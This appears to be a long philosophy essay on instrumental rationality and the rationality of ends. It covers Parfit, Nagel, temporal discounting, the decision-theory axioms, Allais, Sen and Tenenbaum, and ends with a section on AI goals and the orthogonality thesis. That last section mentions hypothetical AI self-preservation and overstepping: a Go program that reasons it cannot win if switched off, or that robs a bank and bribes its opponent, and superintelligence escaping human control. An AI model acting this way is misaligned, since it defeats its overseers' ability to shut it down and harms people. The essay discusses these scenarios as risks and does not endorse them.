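Someone deciding what to do asks both "What shall *I* do?" and "What shall I do *now*?" Parfit argues that if something can be a reason for Ruth but not for her sister, it can also be a reason for Ruth today but not for Ruth in forty years.

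This makes self-interest theory hard to defend against both morality and present-aim theory. A moralist asks why Ruth should care more about her own mild toothache than about a stranger's agony. If she answers that the agony isn't hers, a present-aim theorist can argue in the same way that next year's toothache isn't happening now. The best reply to the present-aim theorist is that a future pain will hurt just as much when it comes. But the moralist can make the same point about the stranger's pain, which hurts no less because it is someone else's.

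The self-interest theorist can point out that next year will one day be the present for Ruth, whereas the stranger will never be Ruth. Parfit grants that this has some force. The difference between times and people is real, but we still need an argument that rationality requires us to respect the boundary between people and ignore the boundary between times.

Past desires make such an argument harder to find. Parfit imagines that he spends fifty years working and giving money to save Venice, and then loses all interest in the city. Throughout those years he wanted Venice to be saved even if he later stopped caring. If it makes no difference when someone has a desire, he may now have a strong reason to go on paying. Most people would say he has none, because he no longer cares. But if desires can stop counting because he no longer has them, it is unclear why desires he doesn't have yet should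 count in full.

A self-interest theorist can avoid this problem by measuring how well a life goes by happiness rather than by fulfilled desires. That is reasonable, but the theorist has then given up trying to base prudence on people's ends.

Full relativity does not show that people may neglect their futures. Parfit notes that a critical present-aim theorist can hold that everyone is rationally required to care equally about all parts of their life, as long as the theorist does not require this to be their strongest concern. The argument is a stronger objection to someone who rejects morality by asking "What is it to me?" but takes prudence for granted, because Ruth at thirty can ask the same question about her pension.

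### Nagel on existing through time

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel tries to show that prudence doesn't depend on a desire. Suppose a man is going to Italy next summer and will have a reason to speak Italian when he gets there. Nagel thinks this already gives him a reason to learn the language, whether or not he now cares how the holiday goes. Such a reason is "timeless", whereas a "dated" reason would hold only at a particular time. *Nagel's Internalism* illustrates how far a timeless reason extends. If the holiday is a reason to learn Italian, it is also a reason to enrol in a beginners' class today.

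Nagel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If all reasons were dated, the man could know that he will have a good reason to speak Italian in July and yet have no reason to prepare for it.
2. To accept this, he would have to treat what happens in July as if it were not part of his own life.
3. But he is a person who lasts through time, and the present is only one of the times at which he exists, all of them equally real.
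4. So someone who recognises only dated reasons does not fully see himself as such a person.

Imprudent people probably don't have to think of themselves in this way. Ruth can believe that she will be the woman without a pension, and that the cold this woman feels will be perfectly real, and still not care. Nagel can answer that she accepts these facts only in theory, and that someone who accepted them in practice would be moved to save. But then accepting them in practice includes being prudent, and an instrumentalist will ask what mistake Ruth makes by accepting them only in theory.

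Another of Nagel's arguments concerns plans that conflict over time. Suppose Ruth now despises comfort but expects to love it at fifty. If only her present aims give her reasons, she may have reason to lock up her savings where her older self can't reach them. Her older self will then have reason to undo this. Nagel objects that a theory of rationality shouldn't encourage people to plot against their future selves.

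Parfit replies that the self-interest theory allows the same conflict between different people, since I may have reason to do what you have reason to undo. If such conflicts discredit a theory, they discredit the self-interest theory too, and we should adopt an impartial morality instead. Nagel took that step himself in 1970, but he later accepted that some reasons hold only for a particular agent. Anyone who accepts this needs to explain why conflict within a life is worse than conflict between lives.

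Perhaps it *is* worse, because one person has to live with both sides of the quarrel. But this would show at most that people have reason to avoid such quarrels, not that they must always give their later aims the same weight as their present ones. Sobel's Reasons Transfer Principle, on which a reason someone will have later gives her a reason now, leads to much the same result as Nagel's argument. The principle doesn't follow from the means-end requirement either.

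### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known attack on the idea that desires are beyond criticism concerns a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain as anyone would.

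This example concerns whether it is irrational not to care about future pain, whereas the agony argument concerned whether people have a reason to avoid it. Parfit thinks it is irrational here, because the man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will come on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. Parfit compares him to someone who cares greatly about strangers who live less than a mile away but hardly at all about those just beyond. Both draw an arbitrary line, unlike a person who cares about nobody else, who may be deplorable without being irrational.

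Sharon Street replies in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that we need to describe the man more fully. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two versions of the case. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday morning he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. For the rest of the week he plots to make sure he suffers on Tuesday, perhaps by hiding the painkillers, and on Tuesday he hunts for them. His life is miserable, but at each moment he may be quite efficiently pursuing what he then cares about.

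Alternatively, he might remain indifferent when Tuesday arrives, feeling what the surgeon was doing but not minding it. But then he wouldn't be in agony as Parfit understands it. On Street's view, such people are very strange, but they make no mistake about what they have reason to do.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* proposes a third interpretation. Whatever its details, there seems to be room for a case between Street's two. Suppose the man hates the pain while it lasts but doesn't regret his choice, because even on Tuesday he thinks that Tuesday's pain is not worth avoiding. He really suffers without changing his mind, and in this version it is hardest to believe that nothing has gone wrong.

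The man's hatred of the pain may give him a reason to stop it while it lasts, but it doesn't give him one on Monday, when he books the operation. If he is fully informed and his desires don't conflict, an instrumentalist has to say that he is choosing well. An instrumentalist also can't call his preference arbitrary, as Michael Smith would, because instrumentalism has to treat it as a taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate.

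### Caring less and changing one's mind

Nobody is indifferent to future Tuesdays, but many people care less about pains and pleasures that are further in the future. Hume noticed that when he considered an action a year in advance, he always resolved to prefer the greater good, but as the time approached he felt drawn to whatever was near. He called this a "natural infirmity", though he didn't think it contrary to reason to prefer one's "acknowledg'd lesser good".

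Hume's remark combines caring less about the future with changing one's mind as it approaches, and people can do the first without the second. Suppose Ruth can have £50 on day 10 or £100 on day 12, and she values a sum *A* that is *t* days away at *A*/(1 + *t*). On day 0, the £50 is worth about 4.5 to her (50/11) and the £100 about 7.7 (100/13), so she prefers to wait for the £100. On day 10, the £50 is worth 50 and the £100, still two days away, is worth only about 33.3, so she takes the £50.

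Her friend Anna discounts at a constant rate, so each day of delay reduces a sum's value by 40%. This is called exponential discounting.

| | £50 on day 10 | £100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth on day 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Ruth on day 9 | 25 | 25 |
| Ruth on day 10 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Anna on day 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Anna on day 10 | 50 | 36 |

On day 0 Anna cares far less than Ruth about anything ten days away. But Anna prefers the £50 throughout, because the value she places on each sum grows by the same proportion as the dates approach. Ruth's preference reverses after day 9, because her concern rises most steeply just before a reward arrives.

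An instrumentalist has no grounds for criticizing Anna. Ruth is a harder case, but she does what she most wants at the time both when she plans to wait on day 0 and when she takes the money on day 10. To say that she should have kept her first preference, we would need a principle about which desires to act on, as with Howard and his injections.

Instrumentalists can still criticise some of what people like Ruth do. If she knows on day 0 that she will be tempted and turns down a friend's offer to collect the £100 for her, she neglects a means to something she wants. If she wrongly expects to hold out, she has a false belief. If she intends to wait and then idly gives up the intention, she breaks the same rule as Jeremy, the wandering student, though that rule goes beyond the means-end requirement. Someone might also exploit Ruth's reversals by offering her a series of trades that leaves her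 poorer, which decision theorists call a money pump.

Both women would be easier to criticise if they cared less about the future only because they pictured it badly. Plato thought that distant pains seem smaller than they are, and if he was right, better informed people would not discount them. Parfit suggests a test. A volunteer must decide whether to endure a certain pain for the sake of a certain pleasure. He imagines both as vividly as he can before he learns when they will happen, and he will take a pill afterwards that makes him forget his decision, so he won't spend the year dreading or looking forward to anything. The experimenters then tell him that the pain would come now and the pleasure in a year, and he narrowly decides against it. They then correct themselves and say that the pleasure would come now and the pain in a year. Parfit thinks he might well accept.

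This is only a thought experiment, but the volunteer's change of mind seems natural. If such a change can happen, caring less about the further future isn't always a failure of imagination, and it isn't always irrational under the deliberative version of the present-aim theory.

### Being glad that pain is over

People also care about whether a pain is past or future. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had his operation. Patients have to stay awake for this operation, and afterwards they take a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today, but she can't remember which. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had the ten hours, and most people would feel the same, even though this means preferring a life with nine more hours of pain.

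This is awkward for self-interest theorists who condemn people like Anna on the ground that it can't matter *when* a pain occurs. If they are right, Parfit's relief is irrational too. A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon can't change that, yet he doesn't think of it as calmly as if it had happened yesterday. This counts against the possible reply that it makes sense to care less about the past because we can't change it.

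Both biases appear to be common outside philosophers' examples. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, reports that studies of how people choose between outcomes at different times suggest that people often discount the past as well as the future. Such studies can measure how widespread a bias is. With the right design, they could also test whether it survives careful thought, which matters to anyone who bases reasons on informed desires. But they can't settle whether the bias is rational, since most people might share a mistake.

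A defender of the bias toward the future may argue that so many people would be unlikely to share it if it weren't justified. Parfit notes that an evolutionary explanation would weaken this argument. Animals that worried about pains they could still avoid would do better than animals that brooded over past ones, whether or not past pain matters less. He adds that the bias is weaker or absent when we think about other people's lives, which suggests that we may not really believe past suffering matters less. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

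Instrumentalists don't have to justify preferences about when pains and benefits occur. They can say that people are relieved when pain is over, that Anna would rather have her money soon, and that neither attitude is a mistake. But they have to say the same about the man who books his operation for Tuesday because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

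## Rational choice in decision theory and economics

An instrumentalist can criticise preferences only if they are incoherent, and the preferences of the man who books his operation for a Tuesday may be coherent. Decision theory, a subject that philosophers share with economists, is an attempt to specify exactly which preferences are coherent. It also covers choices in which a person has several ends and can't be sure what will serve them. Such choices are usual, but the means-end requirement leaves them out because it applies only when a person believes a means is necessary.

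Suppose she is going for a long walk, and there is a 60% chance of rain. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, and would rather carry an umbrella than get wet. Say that these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to her. Decision theorists call such numbers utilities. The expected utility of an action *A* is the average of the utilities *u* of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities *p*:

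EU(*A*) = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + ...

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so according to the theory she should take it. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which then changes the utilities to 8, 4 and 2. The outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. So the utilities have to represent more than a ranking, and we need to know where they come from.

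### The axioms and the theorem

Bentham and Mill thought that utility was pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, and they work out how far apart outcomes are in utility by asking about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Suppose you like Bangkok as much as a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

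This method works only if a person's preferences are orderly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s how orderly they have to be. Let *A* ≽ *B* stand for "she likes *A* at least as much as *B*" and *A* ~ *B* for "she likes them equally". Let *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* be a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and otherwise gives *C*. Their axioms are, in one standard form:

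- Completeness: she can compare any two options. Either *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*.
- Transitivity: her preferences don't go round in circles. If *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*.
- Continuity: some gamble between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one in the middle. If *A* ≽ *B* ≽ *C*, there is a probability *p* for which *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ~ *B*.
- Independence: mixing the same thing into two options doesn't change which she prefers. For any *C* and any *p* above zero, *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

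They proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for cases in which a person isn't given the probabilities and has to rely on her own degrees of belief.

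On this interpretation, utilities describe Ruth's preferences, so the umbrella's higher utility isn't why she prefers it. She needn't calculate anything, as long as her preferences are consistent.

### Reversing every preference

The axioms don't favour any final end over another. Suppose a benefactor cares only about how many of ten patients recover, and gives each recovery a utility of 1. One treatment has an even chance of curing all ten or none, and another is certain to cure four. The benefactor prefers the risky treatment because its expected utility is 5, compared with 4 for the other. A tormentor who wants the patients to stay ill has the opposite preferences, so he chooses the treatment that cures four.

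He prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when she prefers *M* to *L*, so his preferences satisfy the axioms if hers do. She prefers *M* when it has the higher expected utility according to her utility function *u*. In that case *L* has the higher expected utility according to −*u*, so he also maximises expected utility, with −*u* as his utility function. Under any theory of rationality that consists only of these axioms, he is therefore exactly as rational as she is.

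This is a precise form of instrumentalist neutrality, and it applies to Caligula as much as to the tormentor. But the reversal shows only that the axioms don't rule out cruelty. Rationalists can accept all four and add a standard for ends, just as they can with the means-end requirement.

The axioms don't favour selfishness either. Morris and Ripstein point out in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that the theory always concerns an agent's own interests, but these needn't be interests *in* oneself. Someone who wants to set up fair institutions can also maximise expected utility.

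### Tastes in economics

Economists have often wanted a conception of rationality this thin. In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. On his view, economists can tell people what they must give up to achieve their aims, but cannot, as economists, judge whether those aims are worth having.

In 1938, Paul Samuelson tried to do without psychology as well. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, her choice reveals a preference for apples. To be consistent, she must then not buy pears when she could afford apples. This approach became known as revealed preference theory.

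George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("There is no disputing about tastes", 1977). They proposed that economists should assume that people's basic tastes are stable and much the same for everyone, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. For example, a woman may listen to more music every year because listening has built up a skill that lets her get more out of each hour of music, even though her basic tastes have stayed the same.

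Stigler and Becker say there is no disputing about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, don't change and are the same for everyone. This is almost the opposite of the usual reason, which is that tastes differ and nobody's are mistaken. Treating tastes this way may be good economics, but it isn't an argument for instrumentalism, because even if everyone had the same basic tastes, we could still ask whether reason requires them.

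Economists also tend to infer what is better for a person from what she prefers. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) gives a definition common in economics books, that to prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it over the other. In this sense, he prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to brushing them quickly because he thinks it's good for them, but his dentist has been hinting that thorough brushing wears them out. Instrumentalists can agree that what he prefers may be worse for him.

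The definition causes them a different problem. Suppose a man wants a prize and thinks a coin is more likely to land heads, but gets confused and bets on tails. He has chosen the worse means to his end. Savage defines what people think more likely by how they would bet, so the man would count as thinking tails more likely. If we define both his aims and his beliefs by his choices, his choices can't fail to fit them, as with Howard and his injections. Instrumentalists therefore need preferences to be attitudes that explain choices, as most philosophers think they are.

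### Whether the axioms are about means

It isn't obvious that the axioms have anything to do with taking means to ends. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome separates two constraints that followers of Hume accept. The first, about means, is that if you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and don't care about the actions themselves, it is irrational to prefer the second action. The other is consistency, which includes transitivity. If a person violates transitivity among things she wants for their own sake, it is hard to say which end she has failed to pursue.

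The usual answer is that someone with cyclic preferences will lose money to a trader who exploits them. Suppose a collector prefers stamp *A* to stamp *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*, and would pay a pound for each improvement. She owns *A*. A dealer offers her *C* in exchange for *A* and a pound, and she accepts. She then pays a pound to trade *C* for *B*, and another to trade *B* for *A*. She has her original stamp back but is three pounds poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

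This money pump works only if the collector cares about money, trades whenever she prefers what the dealer offers, and doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows what the three offers will be, and that the dealer will leave once she refuses one. She can see that if she ever holds *B*, she will pay for *A* and end up three pounds poorer. So when she holds *C*, she is choosing between keeping it and ending up with *A*, and she prefers *C*. She therefore makes the first swap and refuses the second. She has paid one pound for a stamp she prefers to the one she had, so the dealer hasn't exploited her.

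Philosophers such as Johan Gustafsson have revised the money-pump argument to deal with objections to the simple version. But even a successful version would show only that cyclical preferences can lead a person to lose something else she wants. That is a means-end criticism of what she does when she meets the dealer. It is less clear that the argument shows she is irrational in any way if she never meets one.

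A better argument is that circular preferences can't guide her. If she has to pick one of the three stamps, she will prefer another to whichever she picks. But if a fourth stamp is available that she likes more than any of these, she can take it. Hansson (1996), in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, finds that preferences can guide a single decision without being complete or transitive. To derive completeness and transitivity, he has to assume that the same preferences should also guide choice if some of the options disappear.

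Even that may not be enough if lotteries are among the options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) calls it a common fallacy to equate transitivity with rationality. The paper is about group decisions. The preferences it studies can be cyclic over lotteries, yet each feasible set still contains an option that no other option beats. Similarly, our collector might be content to choose her stamp by rolling a die.

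Completeness is even less like a rule about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone who has no view on how they compare hasn't neglected any means to her ends. Many decision theorists require only that it be possible for her to fill in her missing preferences without breaking the other rules.

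### Allais and attitudes to risk

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem for Independence. In this version, you draw one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. They also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, since they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the bigger prize. But within each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles. Without that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4.

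No utilities fit both preferences. Preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 requires that

0.34*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0)

and preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 requires exactly the reverse.

Two people may agree about how good each prize is and how likely it is, yet differ about whether to secure a decent result or try for a great one. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that they differ in how they take means to their ends, and that instrumental rationality permits both approaches.

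In her theory, a gamble is worth the utility of its worst outcome, plus each possible improvement on that outcome multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the chance of doing at least that well, through a function *r* that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If we measure utility in dollars, gamble 1 is worth

*r*(0.99) × 2,400 + *r*(0.33) × 100

A person whose *r*(*p*) equals *p* maximises expected utility and values gamble 1 at 2,409. A more cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.25. She values gamble 1 at about 2,395, so she prefers the certain 2,400. But she values gamble 3 at about 625 and gamble 4 at about 623, so she prefers gamble 3. These are the preferences that Allais described.

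Defenders of expected utility can correctly say that gamble 1 would almost certainly pay more than gamble 2 if she played thousands of times, but she is playing once. They can also cite a theorem, published by I. J. Good in 1967, that someone who maximises expected utility never does better by refusing free evidence before a decision. Some people who weigh risk as Buchak allows will refuse it, which looks like a poor way to pursue any end. This is a real objection to Buchak's theory. Still, the instruction to take the means to one's ends doesn't determine how to weigh a small chance of disappointment, and it takes a further argument to show that averaging is the only rational way.

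Others save Independence by describing the gambles differently. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If so, the $0 in gamble 1 isn't the same outcome as the $0 in gamble 3, and the preferences are consistent. This is sensible if the person cares about regret, but redescribing outcomes in this way could make any preferences consistent.

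### Maurice's holidays

Broome uses this problem to argue that instrumentalists can't even keep transitivity. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But when offered only mountaineering or home, Maurice chooses mountaineering, so his preferences seem to be circular.

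Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas turning down Rome wouldn't. So there are two ways of staying at home, and his preferences form a consistent ranking. He likes staying at home instead of going to Rome best, followed by going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

Anyone can describe an option partly by what they turned down for it. If we always describe options this way, the same outcome never appears in two different pairs, so choices between pairs can't form a circle and transitivity rules out no pattern of choice. Broome thinks transitivity has content only if we say that some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference. We could refuse to count Maurice's two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, or count them as different and require him to be indifferent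 between them. Either way, we would be assessing the rationality of what he cares about.

A moderate Humean, in Broome's terms, thinks that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. An extreme Humean thinks that no combination is irrational either. Broome concludes that the moderate "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

Dreier replies by asking whether Maurice cares about the difference. If he would rather stay at home without having turned down the mountains than go mountaineering, then avoiding cowardice matters to him and his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or has noticed and has nothing to say about it, they are irrational. So people can still violate transitivity, and whether Maurice does depends on his own concerns.

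Mamou objects that Dreier's test can focus on the wrong difference. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, rather than because of cowardice. She may fail a test about mountains even though she is just as consistent as Maurice. Dreier could ask about every such difference, but Mamou thinks this would demand too much of people. It seems enough that the person cares about some difference, whether or not she has checked all the pairs.

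The greater difficulty is that nobody could ever face the choice Dreier asks about, because if mountaineering is one of the options, staying at home means turning it down. If preference is defined as a disposition to choose, it is therefore unclear what Maurice's answer could mean. But an instrumentalist who shares Fehige's view of desires can say that Maurice imagines a day at home without the option of mountaineering, and notices how the thought pleases him.

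Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently, arguing that decision theory assumes a description of the options already includes everything the person cares about, and then tests for consistency. On this view, a separate theory determines how to describe the options. This is a fair account of the axioms, but it postpones Broome's question, because the separate theory must still specify which differences between options count. These could be the differences the person does care about, which returns us to Dreier's position, or the ones worth caring about, in which case Broome was right.

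I think Dreier's answer works and lets instrumentalists keep the consistency requirements, but it means they can't establish that someone has violated them just by watching what he does. The same is true of the constraint on means, since it applies only to someone who doesn't care about the actions themselves. For example, a man who takes the slow train when he could have taken the fast one may simply like slow trains.

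Broome also interprets utility as a measure of how good outcomes are, rather than how much someone prefers them, which instrumentalists can't do. The mathematics is the same, but the theory is no longer neutral about ends, because the numbers that represent the tormentor's preferences would be false as measures of goodness. José Luis Bermúdez objects that such a theory can't guide action, because people can't use the betterness relation itself in their reasoning, according to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

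### Sen's apples

Amartya Sen reached a related conclusion in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Suppose your host lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and will eat the other. You choose a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if she offers you a large apple and a small one, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle, yet there is nothing wrong with them.

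Sen also describes someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the extra option. Sen infers that we can't call choices consistent or inconsistent without looking beyond them, to the person's aims, values or manners. This is a good objection to treating the axioms as rules about choice alone. Instrumentalists can accept it, because they judge a person's choices by her own aims.

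In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objected to using one ranking for what a person chooses, what is in her interest and what makes her happy. He tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and is upset when B takes the large one. B asks which one A would have taken. A says the smaller one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

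The answer would be fair if the first boy enjoyed seeing other people eat large apples, which Sen calls sympathy. But the boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, without enjoying it, which Sen calls commitment. Sen thinks an economic man who can't tell sympathy from commitment is a fool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sen's suggestion that each person needs three rankings, one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy, and one for commitments.

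This is a bigger problem for economists who infer people's welfare from their choices than for instrumentalists. If the boy wants to be polite for its own sake, politeness is one of his ends, and he can choose good or bad means to it.

### Long projects

Sergio Tenenbaum thinks a theory of rational choice shouldn't start with preferences. In *Rational Powers in Action I*, an outline of his 2020 book, he argues that most of what we do takes time and has a goal we haven't fully specified. Someone writing a book hasn't settled in advance how good or how long it must be, or when she will finish. Tenenbaum suspects that all our ends are like this.

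One more hour of television will make no difference to whether a writer finishes her book, so she may reasonably prefer an hour of television to an hour of writing. The same is true of the next hour. If she always acts on this preference, she never writes the book. This is a difficulty for a theory of preferences at a moment, because she may never have chosen against her preferences at the time.

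A decision theorist can reply that she should compare whole years rather than single hours. But she may not know exactly how much television is too much, and even once she has chosen a pattern, each hour can still look like a harmless exception. Tenenbaum instead starts from what she is doing. She is writing a book, and an instrumentally rational person who is doing that takes enough steps to get it written. The theory still gives no grounds for criticizing her end. Tenenbaum's own example is a plan to put up a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his back garden, which may be stupid without being instrumentally irrational.

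Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, argues that a theory that starts from action leaves out some clear failures of instrumental rationality. Suppose a swimmer intends to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that he must register online now, but doesn't intend to register. He is incoherent, although he hasn't yet done anything towards swimming in the race. Tenenbaum could say that forming the intention already began the action and that a gap followed, much as someone baking a cake may stop to check on the cat. Brunero answers that if the swimmer never takes any step, there is no action for the gap to be part of. He suggests letting intentions count as starting points too, which would take little away from the theory.

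His other objection concerns Tenenbaum's rule that people are irrational if they knowingly fail to pursue some sufficient means to an end they are pursuing. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmail would work but refuses to use it. Instead she lobbies a committee, unsure whether this will succeed, yet she isn't irrational. Tenenbaum can say that her end has become *trying* to get permission, and lobbying is enough for that.

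But suppose that Patty only has to collect some paperwork from the mathematics building, and she is unwilling to because she has an intense phobia of the place. She lobbies the committee instead. If unwillingness excuses her in the first case, it seems to excuse her here too, but Brunero thinks it shouldn't. He concludes that we have to ask whether she has good reasons for being unwilling.

These objections don't show that preferences were the right starting point, because Tenenbaum's complaint about long projects could be correct even if his replacement needs repair. An instrumentalist might also distinguish the two cases without judging Patty's reasons. Refusing to blackmail the dean serves another of her ends, treating people decently, whereas she may wish she weren't afraid of the mathematics building. But if she cares about staying out of the building for its own sake, as much as she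 cares about not blackmailing anyone, the instrumentalist has to excuse her in both cases.

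## What skill at means-end reasoning shows about an agent's ends

Instrumentalists hold that a person's final ends can't be irrational, but it doesn't follow that good reasoners are equally likely to have any ends at all. The madman who wants a nuclear war might be making no mistake of reason, even if hardly anyone clever enough to start one would want to. Conversely, his end might be irrational even if plenty of clever people shared it. So whether ends can be irrational is a separate question from whether an agent's skill at reaching its ends is evidence of what those ends are. The second question matters in research on artificial intelligence, because people would like to know what a machine far better than humans at getting results would try to achieve. Researchers in that field usually say "goal" where philosophers say "end".

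### A planner with a replaceable goal

Imagine a robot in a room divided into a three-by-three grid of cells, with a wall filling the middle cell. Its planning program takes a map and a goal cell as inputs. The program writes 0 in the goal cell, 1 in each open cell beside it, 2 in each unnumbered open cell beside those, and so on. The robot then keeps moving to a neighbouring cell with a lower number, never diagonally.

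| Row | Goal at bottom right | Goal at top right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Middle | 3, wall, 1 | 3, wall, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2 |

If the robot starts at the top left, it reaches the bottom right in four moves or the top right in two, and no route is shorter. A programmer can give it a different goal by changing one input and leaving the rest of the program alone.

In this design, the robot's skill is the same whichever reachable goal it has, so someone who knows only that it takes the shortest route can't tell where it is going. But the example doesn't show how likely each goal is. If most buyers keep the charging dock at the bottom right and send the robot there, most of these robots will head for the bottom right. The example also doesn't show that every agent stores its goals separately from its skills, and people don't seem to.

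### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) generalises the point in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The only final goal of a superintelligent machine, one that far exceeds human abilities, might be to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

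The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not be able to represent a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because learning something new could not then by itself give an agent a new goal. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

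The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on instrumentalism. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, since the man could be an excellent planner either way. A rationalist about ends can therefore accept the thesis and say that some superb planners would be irrational. The thesis doesn't support instrumentalism either, because, like the neutrality of the axioms of decision theory, it leaves open whether agents can fail to meet other standards.

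In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, which concerns only whether highly intelligent agents with a given goal can exist. It excludes goals too complicated to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to design such an agent would have to fail. Armstrong imagines a powerful being who promises the designers great rewards if they succeed, threatens to destroy them if they fail, and assures them that nobody will ever run the program. It is hard to believe that they would still fail.

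This is a good argument about which agents are possible. Armstrong accepts that the first advanced machines will be built by particular teams with their own aims, who will probably try to give the machines a narrow range of goals. For these designers, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that making a machine intelligent isn't enough to make its goals good.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

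Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a common use of the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could end the human species as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

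Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes meaning between them. In the first premise, it means human-like general intelligence, but greater. In the second, it means skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out which problem matters, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a much better program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a program could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so far beyond the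 board couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

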